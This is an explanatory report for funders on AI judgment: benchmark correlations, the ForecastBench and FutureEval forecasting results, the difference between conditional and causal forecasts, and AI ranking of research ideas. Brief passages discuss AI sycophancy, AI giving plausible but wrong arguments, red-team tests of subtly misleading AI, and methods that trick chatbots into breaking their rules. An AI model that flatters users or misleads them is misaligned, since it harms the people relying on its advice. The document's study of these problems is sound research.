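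The gap could do harm even if AI's judgment never gets worse. Dai worries that AI may learn to produce plausible arguments faster than it learns to produce correct ones, which could slow philosophy and strategy in absolute terms. The foundation might face a similar problem if AI made it very easy for charities to write persuasive applications but reviewers got no better at finding the mistakes in them.

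Finnveden and Dai largely agree about feedback but differ over whether anyone can make up for the lack of it. For forecasting, Finnveden would start with questions about tomorrow's news, which supply huge amounts of training data. Questions about the next 1 to 12 months supply less, but enough to compare styles of reasoning. For questions beyond a year, he expects no outcomes to train on, so people would have to judge the AI's reasoning, guided by whatever worked on the 1-to-12-month questions. He would also have testers try to make the AI subtly misleading, to see whether its users notice. If they don't, people should assume that a deceptive AI could mislead them about longer-range questions too.

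This plan makes sense for bednets, where next year's events resemble those of the year after. It is less convincing for the effects of an entirely new technology, and it helps little with philosophy, where there may be no easier questions with known answers. Dai points out that philosophers who have read the same arguments still reach different conclusions, so more arguments from AI may not settle anything. He thinks some of these problems need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to do it well.

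People can learn from far fewer examples than current AI needs. If AI's judgment can improve only after a breakthrough that lets AI learn as efficiently as people do, that breakthrough would probably speed up robotics and biology as well. AI would then gain good judgment at the same time as the dangerous capabilities it was supposed to precede.

Dai has also suggested that the opposite could happen, because science and technology may have to wait for experiments while strategy and philosophy can continue by thought alone. He was not sure what followed from this, but it does mean that fast progress in mathematics isn't enough to predict that biology will advance faster than strategy. Companies also have some reason to improve AI's judgment, since a scientist who can't tell whether an experiment measures the right thing is not much use. To the extent that they do, the gap will narrow without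 altruists' help.

### How closely AI's abilities move together

Researchers can partly test this by comparing many models' scores on many benchmarks. If a single general ability accounts for most of the differences in scores, models that do well on one benchmark will usually do well on the others.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used this approach to find out whether benchmarks for AI safety measure anything besides general capability. They took 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put each on a common scale with mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the 12 scores along which the models differ most. If z_ij is model i's standardised score on benchmark j, and w_j is that benchmark's weight, the model's general capability score is

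C_i = w_1 z_i1 + w_2 z_i2 + … + w_12 z_i12.

This one number captured 71% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78% among 27 base models, which have not gone through post-training. Ren and colleagues then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. A higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

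| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Winning users' votes (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Avoiding social bias when a question is ambiguous (BBQ) | −0.37 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
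| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 0.40 as low. The models were from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 generation, so the figures are dated. At the time, more capable models had more knowledge of ethics and repeated fewer misconceptions, but they also had more knowledge that would help someone make a weapon and were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

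The correlations can serve as a rough version of Finnveden's first filter. When a desirable property is closely correlated with general capability, Ren and colleagues expect later models to improve at it anyway, so they recommend working on something else. By that standard, avoiding common misconceptions was a poor target in 2024, and resisting flattery was a better one.

Their results on calibration bear more directly on forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of models' confidence in their answers to academic multiple-choice questions. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models. Calibration error alone, which compares stated confidence with how often the model is right at that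 confidence level, had a correlation of only 0.20.

Suppose half of a foundation's programmes reach their targets. One forecaster gives every programme a 50% chance. Another gives half of them a 90% chance and the rest 10%, and the programmes in each group succeed at exactly those rates. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the second has a better Brier score (0.09 against 0.25, where lower is better) because they know more about the programmes.

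Ren and colleagues therefore recommend using calibration error to measure honesty about uncertainty separately from general capability. But good calibration isn't enough for a foundation choosing a grant, since a forecaster who always answers 50% can be well calibrated. The foundation mostly needs extra knowledge, which rises with general capability. Work on calibration is still worth considering, because it adds little to general capability and companies may neglect it. The chat models in the study had 11.5% more calibration error on average than the base models, so companies' ordinary training seems to have made calibration worse.

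### Newer models

AI models that score well on one benchmark still tend to score well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard from 6 July 2026 run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The main sample contained 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and one component captured 79% of the total variance. Some models appear more than once, at different settings for how much effort to spend on a question, so the sample provides less independent evidence than 96 separate models would.

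Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require using software. Zhu expected that these might measure a distinct ability, but they did not form a separate factor. Still, describing each model with three numbers predicted a missing economic score slightly better than using one number. The average squared error fell by 0.037, on a scale where a benchmark's total variance is 1. This result came from simple linear methods, which predicted best. With more flexible methods based on decision trees, one number predicted better than three.

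Other recent studies also suggest that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, with some exceptions. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models, although its data also came from Artificial Analysis. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variance on five benchmarks, but the correlation between a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge was only 0.04. Some correlations in that study are based on as few as five models, so one low correlation is weak evidence that programming and knowledge are separate.

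The number of abilities that researchers find also depends on their methods. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Another study found two, one of them a general ability that affected every test. Zhu mentions a 2026 study that found eight.

Different companies' models have different strengths and weaknesses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) rates each model with a single number, which predicts most scores well. The paper also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, strong programming with weak vision and mathematics. This profile was common among Anthropic's Claude models and was named "Claudiness". A developer can evidently end up, intentionally or not, with a model that is unusually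 uneven for its time.

### What correlations reveal about steering

In a group of children aged 4 to 10, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because foot size and vocabulary both increase with age. Teaching a child new words won't make their feet grow. AI models' scores on different benchmarks may rise together for a similar reason. Each new generation of models has more computing power, more data and better training methods, and its developers try to improve nearly everything at once.

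Researchers can remove some of this shared growth statistically. Zhu adjusted the scores for each model's release date, and the main factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to about 60%. Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size on an older leaderboard, and Zhu reports that the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. So a good deal of the relationship comes from models getting newer and bigger, but much of it remains after these adjustments. The rest could be because the abilities depend on the same mechanisms, or because some companies are better than others at improving every ability.

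Even with a correlation of 0.79 between two benchmarks, models with equal scores on one would still vary on the other, with a standard deviation about 0.6 times as large as among all models. Some of that variation is noise, but some may be ability that a developer could improve. A donor needs to know how raising one ability affects the others, and none of these studies tested that. The benchmarks also cover little of what Finnveden means by understanding. Zhu's leaderboard tests academic knowledge, scientific programming, retrieval from long documents, following instructions and paid work, so it gives little direct evidence about how well models forecast or give policy advice.

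Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, propose a better test of spillover, which they call "capabilities externalities". Researchers should measure how much a method advances its safety goal and how much it improves general capabilities. The method deserves credit for making AI safer only if it improves the balance between the two. More cautious researchers should look for methods that barely affect general capabilities.

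Suppose that in ordinary AI development, every 10-point gain at finding errors in charity calculations comes with an 8-point gain in programming. A project that raises error-finding by 10 points and programming by 2 improves the balance, though it fails the stricter test. A project that raises both by 10 points is worse than ordinary progress, even if the reviewer is very useful to the foundation.

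Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the rule with anomaly detection, which is noticing that an input is unlike anything the model has seen before. Image models that classify pictures more accurately also tend to detect anomalies better, but some methods improved anomaly detection without substantially improving accuracy. This is the best evidence here that deliberate work can separate two abilities that normally improve together, though detecting unusual pictures is a much narrower skill than judging a health policy.

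Hendrycks and Mazeika were less sure about Finnveden's kind of project. They listed AI that improves political leaders' decisions as a "tentative" area for safety research, with lower priority if spillover proves hard to avoid. They also advised safety researchers against advancing reasoning and truth-finding in general, since many other people already do. Finnveden's second filter follows similar logic, but he thinks some neglected work on truth-finding remains. He doesn't report spillover measurements for any of his projects. Hendrycks and Mazeika also coauthored *Safetywashing*, so their rule and the correlations in that paper come partly from the same people.

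The rule can miss spillover if researchers test only the model they have changed. If the project built a scaffold, testing the bare model would show no effect, so the researchers would have to try the scaffold on programming or biology to see whether it helps there. A rich company might also apply a published training method on a far larger scale. For that reason, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask whether a method could be used to increase general capabilities.

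A donor could build such a test into a grant. The grantee would train one copy of an open model on corrected charity calculations and another on the same amount of ordinary text, then test both on finding errors in new charity calculations, on programming and on hazardous biology. The second copy is necessary because extra training of almost any kind may raise some scores. If the first copy improved much more than the second at finding errors, but no more at programming or hazardous biology, the donor would have evidence of steering, which leaderboards can't provide.

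## AI forecasters and the questions funders need answered

General leaderboards are a poor guide to how well AI forecasts, but some tests measure forecasting directly. On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. But the child health foundation usually needs a forecast of what its own grant would change, and researchers have barely begun to test AI on that.

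### How a forecasting system works

Suppose the foundation asks whether at least 60% of households in a district will still be using their bednets in two years. A chatbot could give a probability immediately, whereas a forecasting system has a scaffold that makes one or more models research the question first. Cassi AI's system, which leads one of the main benchmarks, is an example. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how it works.

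The system first generates sub-questions and search queries. For the bednets, these might cover how quickly nets tear, how many families in neighbouring districts kept using theirs, and whether the government plans another distribution. The system then retrieves material and filters out anything irrelevant or out of date. Several language models forecast from what remains, and another analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

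Other successful systems have similar parts. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that 86% of the winners in one 2025 tournament combined several forecasts. Systems that used more search services also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42), although no single service gave a significant advantage. The correlation may partly reflect the builders' overall effort. Correcting finished forecasts for past over- or underconfidence improved the Brier score by 0.016 on yes/no questions.

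### Scoring a forecast

For a yes/no question, the Brier score is

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the system gives the bednet question an 80% chance and the households do keep using their nets, it scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If they stop, it scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

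This rule rewards honesty. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right disappears only when p equals q, so forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. The other term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. Even a perfect forecaster averages 0.16 on events that have an 80% chance of happening, so scores are comparable only when the questions are equally hard.

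The formula also shows why systems combine forecasts. If three models give probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that then happens, their scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. Their average forecast, 70%, scores 0.09. On this measure, the average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores, though it can score worse than the best individual forecast.

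### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The best-known comparison of AI forecasters with human experts is ForecastBench (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its human experts are superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts. Every two weeks the institute issues 500 questions about future events, whose answers can't be in any model's training data.

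Half the questions are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated statistics. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over the following months. The rest are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. One of these asked whether the United States would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu by the end of 2025. The two types count equally toward the overall score, and the institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions each forecaster answered.

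*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that in October 2025 superforecasters still led, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model. On a scale from always answering 50% to perfect foresight, superforecasters were 68% of the way along and GPT-4.5 was 60%. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. If that trend continued, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

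By July 2026 the institute judged that several systems had probably caught up with the superforecasters. It tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as they were. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that, if the two were equally accurate, luck alone would produce a difference at least this large in the tested direction 41% of the time. All four values are above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting equality, but they don't prove equality, since a test with too few questions could also miss a real gap.

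On market questions, Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute considered this somewhat important because market questions more often concern unusual, one-off events. It also warned that the uncertainty intervals overlapped substantially and that its results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Old human forecasts and visible market prices

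The superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares models that keep improving with human performance from two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute makes the same point more mildly among its own caveats. GPT-4.5, for example, had answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so the institute had to compare them indirectly, through other models that shared questions with each. This indirect comparison becomes less reliable over time.

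Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its research found that teams beat individuals. A foundation that hires a good team might therefore get better forecasts than those behind ForecastBench's human score. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the old human forecasts, though the participants might still work largely alone.

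The other objection is that, on the main leaderboard, the institute gives forecasters the market's price for each market question, which they can use as a ready-made probability. GPT-4.5 mostly copied these prices (its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with them), and Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that this revealed little about the model's own ability.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the 527 entries that had enough resolved questions with the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of comparisons. The comparison slightly favored the market, because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, while forecasters had seen one from ten days earlier. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to a significant improvement, with Brier scores 0.022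 and 0.017 better than the market's.

The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and some wrote that they relied on them, so the objection doesn't show that Cassi's system had an unfair advantage. But most systems got much of their accuracy from the market. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

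Those test models couldn't search the web, so a full forecasting system would lose less. But the foundation's questions have no market price to start from, because nobody trades on bednet use in one district. The foundation should therefore give more weight to tests in which the systems can't see good human forecasters' predictions.

### FutureEval

Metaculus has run such a test since 2024. In FutureEval, developers enter automated forecasters, or bots, in seasonal tournaments, and a team of ten experienced "Pros" answers some of the same questions. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so that bots can't copy them. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of these.

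To choose a bot team, Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions the Pros had not answered and took the top ten. This stops a bot from getting onto the team through good luck on the very questions that decide the contest. Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts and compared them question by question. In its head-to-head score, zero means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

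| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots made no visible progress against the Pros for a year and then nearly closed the gap. In summer 2026 the remaining difference was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). Pros still took the top four individual places, but in the spring nine of the ten Pros had beaten every bot.

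Bigger teams of bots did not do better. In the summer, the team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while the team of all 274 scored −12.08. Averaging in more forecasts removes errors only when those forecasts contain useful information, and most of the other bots seem to have added mainly errors.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. In late August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he thinks the best language models are now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that they couldn't compete. He works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, but he still calls such tournaments more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

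### Why the two tests can disagree

In July 2026, ForecastBench results suggested that AI and human forecasters were at parity, while Good Judgment cited Metaculus's reports that its Pros led AI by a large margin. Much of this disagreement arose because the latest published comparison with the Pros was about a year old. The spring 2026 result appeared only in September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026).

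The two tests could still give different results in future. FutureEval's Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, which makes the comparison fairer, but a hundred questions are too few to detect a small gap. ForecastBench has far more questions for the machines, but only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. Half of its questions come from statistics, where a machine's ability to look up many past figures helps most. FutureEval compares a team of bots with a team of people, while ForecastBench scores each entry separately.

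FutureEval also includes numerical and multiple-choice questions. In spring 2026 the bots did better than the Pros on the 21 numerical questions (3.47) and worse on the 9 multiple-choice questions (−5.02), but these are small samples. Neither benchmark is a good guide to every kind of question, and neither tests whether AI can predict the effects of a foundation's funding.

### What happens if the foundation pays

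De Neufville thinks the harder problem may now be using forecasts, since people can rarely decide what to do from the probability of one outcome. The foundation wants to compare what would happen if it funded a programme with what would happen if it didn't. It might ask for a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens. For example, it could ask how likely child deaths are to fall in a district that adopts the vaccination payments.

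An accurate answer could badly mislead a funder. Imagine 100 districts, half of them well governed. Eighty percent of the well-governed districts adopt a programme, compared with 20% of the others. The programme has no effect on deaths, which fall in 60% of well-governed districts and 30% of the others, whether or not they adopt it.

| Districts | Adopt the programme | Deaths fall among these | Don't adopt | Deaths fall among these |
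|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 well governed | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| 50 others | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| All 100 | 50 | 27 (54%) | 50 | 18 (36%) |

A forecaster who gives adopting districts a 54% chance of a fall in deaths and the rest 36% is exactly right, and nobody who knows only which districts adopted the programme can expect a better Brier score. But the 18-point difference comes entirely from governance. If the foundation paid for the programme in all 100 districts, deaths would fall in 45 of them, the same number as if it paid for none.

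Statisticians write the conditional probability as P(Y | X) and the causal one as P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that somebody steps in and makes X happen. Here the two calculations use the same death rates but different mixtures of districts:

P(deaths fall | adopts) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

P(deaths fall | do(adopt)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

The conditional forecast uses the mixture found among districts that adopted, 80% of which are well governed, while the causal forecast uses the mixture among all districts, because the foundation's money doesn't improve any district's government.

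AI systems do give answers of this kind. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage if American legislators passed a pause in 2026 on training the most advanced AI models, and an 8% chance if they didn't. Its explanation was that the United States would pass such a law so quickly only after a severe shock, which would also make damage more likely. This reasoning is sensible, but a legislator who saw only the two numbers might conclude that a pause causes disasters.

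A foundation has a similar problem with its own choices. An employee of FutureSearch points out in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* that a donation is evidence that a project will succeed, since the donor wouldn't have given to one that looked likely to fail. A forecaster who learns that the foundation chose a charity may raise their estimate of the charity's chances for that reason alone.

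### Turning conditional forecasts into causal ones

One solution is to hold the other causes fixed. In the example, the foundation could ask separately about well-governed districts and other districts. The forecast would be 60% in one group and 30% in the other, with or without the programme, so the foundation would see that the programme has no effect. The blogger Alexander (2026) suggests in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI makes this practical on a larger scale. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, which would be far too many for people to work through, but AI could do it for more money.

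This works only if the list includes the factors that matter. If it omits governance, 1,024 combinations of other factors could still leave the false 18-point effect in place. Holding too much fixed can also hide a real effect. If the foundation asks about districts with equal vaccination rates, it removes the route by which a payment for vaccination could save lives.

FutureSearch, which sells forecasts, uses a simpler method. It tells its system to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision, and to forecast separately what would happen if that person chose each option, including how other people would respond. The company thinks this works when one identifiable person is making the decision and supplies the relevant background, and when the decision is soon and hard to reverse.

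The foundation's grant could meet these conditions if one officer makes the final choice. A district's decision to adopt the programme does not meet them, because it depends on officials the foundation can't control, who may change their minds later. FutureSearch says its method works about as well as a great human adviser, but it bases this on reading the system's reasoning. Its published track record covers ordinary forecasts and doesn't include measured effects of decisions.

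### Testing AI on conditional and causal questions

There is very little evidence on how well AI answers conditional questions. Alexander spoke with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute and reports that, about a year earlier, the institute had tested AI on such questions and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The staff expected gradual improvement. In November 2026 they thought AI was still behind top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. They expected a better measurement within months. In June 2026 a forecasting researcher wrote in *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* that, as far as he could tell, nobody had ever evaluated the accuracy of conditional forecasts.

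Scoring these questions is difficult because nobody observes what the other choice would have led to. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities, trade and fight. They stopped each game at turn 60, gave the models a report of about 300 lines, and asked what would happen later. For causal questions, they could copy a saved game, change one thing and play on to find the correct answer.

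Nine models forecast games that had been altered by switching a civilisation's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold. Each model forecast first from the ordinary report and then with the change mentioned. Mentioning the change improved every model's average forecast, but only slightly, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, had more trouble. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when Lee and colleagues added a condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the switch to a republic, its score worsened to 0.360, which is worse than it would have scored by answering 50% every time. The word "if" is unlikely to have been the problem, since adding the irrelevant condition didn't hurt its score. The model may have misjudged what a republic does in the game.

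Lee and colleagues call these experiments demonstrations, and one bad result from one older model is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The method is more valuable than the numbers so far. But Freeciv's civilisations follow fixed rules, while ministries and other donors adapt to what a foundation does, so good performance in the game would be encouraging but wouldn't show that AI can forecast the effects of a grant.

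### Looking years ahead

Funders also care about longer periods than the main benchmarks cover. In the Freeciv games, the nine models' average Brier score on ordinary questions rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so the errors came from forecasting.

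Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found a weakness in models' forecasts of things whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop. They gave models the first 12 weeks of measles figures from 1,339 pre-vaccine American outbreak seasons and asked for a range of possible case numbers in later weeks. More capable models tended to be more accurate two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate at 20 weeks (−0.41).

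The problem was at the top of the range, where each model had to estimate a number that cases had only a 10% chance of exceeding. The more capable models detected the accelerating growth and set this number very high, but most outbreaks peaked and declined. The same happened with COVID-19 cases, hyperinflation and house prices before the 2008 crash, but not with influenza, which grew less explosively.

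A Brier score can hide this error. Suppose the foundation asks whether a district will have more than 1,000 measles cases. One model's worst case is 3,000 and another's is 300,000, but both might give a 30% chance of passing 1,000 and get the same score. A foundation deciding how many vaccine doses to stockpile would act very differently on the two forecasts. Merrill and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the whole range of a forecast as well as yes/no answers.

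The main tests gave the models numbers without labels. When Merrill and colleagues told them which country's COVID-19 cases they were forecasting, more capable models once again did better than weaker ones. For measles, saying the figures described a communicable disease removed most of the effect at 20 weeks. Labels made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models could usually identify the crisis when asked. The foundation should describe what it wants forecast, but it can't assume a good description will fix the worst case.

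Many philanthropic forecasts can't be checked for years. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) compares three estimates of the probability that the American rate of colds would halve by 2040, given a new philanthropic project against respiratory infections. FutureSearch's system gave 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the wording. Until the outcome is known in 2040, their agreement offers some reassurance against gross mistakes, but all three could have relied on the same published evidence and shared its errors.

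### Forecasting AI progress

Donors who want protective AI tools to arrive before dangerous ones need to forecast AI progress. Alexander expects these donors to be among the first to use automated forecasts, because many already take forecasting seriously. But he reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI solved one within months.

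A single surprise proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes an older example, in which Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's influential models of when advanced AI would arrive underestimated the growth of "effective compute" (the computing power used for AI, adjusted for better algorithms).

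ForecastBench's makers also predicted too late a date, though their error was smaller. They expected AI to reach parity with superforecasters in November 2026, and it probably did so in July. July was well inside their interval, so the forecast was still useful. According to Alexander, some experts doubt that forecasting AI is a special problem.

A donor could allow for the pattern by planning for earlier dates than the forecasts give. In the outbreak example, the detector and the danger might both arrive sooner than expected, with the same gap between them. But hospitals would still need 3 months to install the detector, and a two-year project might finish too late to help. A donor who corrects too far may also rush out a poor tool or give up on work that still had time to succeed.

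### Has an AI forecast changed a grant?

No altruistic funder appears to have publicly reported changing a grant because of an AI forecast. The closest example is a trial that FutureSearch ran itself and described in *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*. Its system assessed 18 AI safety proposals at three funding levels. For each, it estimated the chance that a suitable outside body would visibly rely on the work by the end of 2028. The assessments cost $57 in total.

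The company listed the proposals by how much full funding would raise that chance. Dividing the gain by the amount requested gives a quite different order:

| Proposal and outcome | Amount requested | Chance with no grant | Chance with full grant | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 legislators outside the US sign its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 3.1 points |
| Token taxes: an official document cites its policy memo | $370,000 | 41% | 62% | 5.7 points |
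| AI Safety Camp: safety groups adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 points |
| Forethought: two official documents cite its research | $2.9 million | 12% | 21% | 0.3 points |

This is not a ranking by value, as FutureSearch also cautions. Two adopted outputs from a training camp may matter much less than 250 legislators' signatures, and the gain may not be proportional to the money. Someone still has to judge how much good each outcome would do.

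The forecasts were also uncertain. For comparison, FutureSearch asked Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent, about three of the proposals. Claude estimated that a project on verifying AI training had a 28% chance of success without a grant, while FutureSearch's system estimated 11%. This 17-point difference was about as large as the 16 points that the $2.47 million grant was expected to add. Claude found relevant facts that FutureSearch's system missed, including that the project's leader sat on a European advisory panel. On ControlAI, FutureSearch's system was more careful than Claude, which accepted the organisation's own count of its supporters.

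Large funders have shown interest in forecasting, but they haven't shown that AI forecasts guide their grants. Open Philanthropy's *FutureSearch benchmark for language model forecasting* records a grant of $606,600 to test how well AI forecasts geopolitical events. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, no longer has its Forecasting Fund but still makes some forecasting grants. It says its grantmakers often write down probabilities for the outcomes of their own grants. Those records could be used to compare AI with experienced staff, but they cover only grants the organisation made, so they wouldn't show what would have happened without the money.

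A foundation could get closer to the answer by running a lottery among proposals it finds equally attractive. It would first have the AI estimate each proposal's chance of success with and without a grant, then fund half at random. The difference in success rates between the halves would estimate the average effect of funding, which the foundation could compare with the average effect the AI predicted. With 20 proposals in each half and success rates near 50%, chance alone would typically shift that difference by about 16 percentage points, as much as the effects FutureSearch predicted. With 200 in each half, the shift would be about 5 points. Few foundations have 400 equally attractive proposals, so several would probably have to pool their results.

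## AI systems that choose which research to do

The child health foundation can't pay for every survey or trial its staff think of. Choosing among them takes research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results. In machine learning, where researchers can usually score an outcome, AI systems now match or beat specialists at some parts of this judgment. There is less evidence from fields that altruists care about, and it is more mixed.

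### What better guesses are worth

Suppose researchers bring the foundation ten ideas for new health programmes. Three would work, but nobody knows which. Each trial costs $100,000 and the foundation has $300,000, so it can test three ideas. If it picks them at random, it will find 0.9 that work on average.

An AI system could rank the ideas first. A system of limited accuracy can be modeled as a raffle in which each bad idea has one ticket and each good idea has w tickets. The system draws tickets until it has three different ideas. A good idea would be drawn before a bad one with probability w/(w + 1), so giving each good idea three tickets makes the system 75% accurate.

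| How often a good idea ranks above a bad one | Expected good ideas among the three funded | Spending per good idea |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random choice) | 0.90 | $333,000 |
| 60% | 1.13 | $265,000 |
| 75% | 1.56 | $193,000 |
| 90% | 2.18 | $138,000 |
| 100% | 3.00 | $100,000 |

If the ranking is 75% accurate, the foundation finds about as many good ideas from three trials as from five chosen at random. Even 60% accuracy increases the number found by about a quarter over random choice. Both gains assume that the ranking costs far less than the trials.

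### Predicting which of two ideas works better

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of ranking on AI research in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. Both results in a pair came from the same paper, which made the comparison fairer. A language model wrote a description of each method that left out its results. Each pair was compared on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them. Students then checked the test pairs against the original papers.

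This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one idea published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. Without special training, the leading models of the time did about as well as chance, even when they could look up related papers. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on the 6,000 older pairs, its accuracy rose from about 52% to 77%.

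They also recruited 25 researchers who study language-processing software and gave them 45 pairs on topics they knew. Five researchers judged each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the AI system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the fact, would have raised the human score only to 27. But the researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, and they would probably think much longer before working for months on an idea of their own.

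A harder test used 35 unpublished ideas, about half from an AI agent and half from human researchers. Other researchers had already tested the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the existing method it was meant to improve on and dropped the ties, leaving 33 pairs. The system picked the better of the two in 21 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

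The system might also have learned shallow habits, such as preferring the more complicated idea. Wen and colleagues checked 289 possible habits. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% where the habit favored the right answer and 68.5% where it favored the wrong one. Such habits seem to help it somewhat, but they don't account for most of its accuracy.

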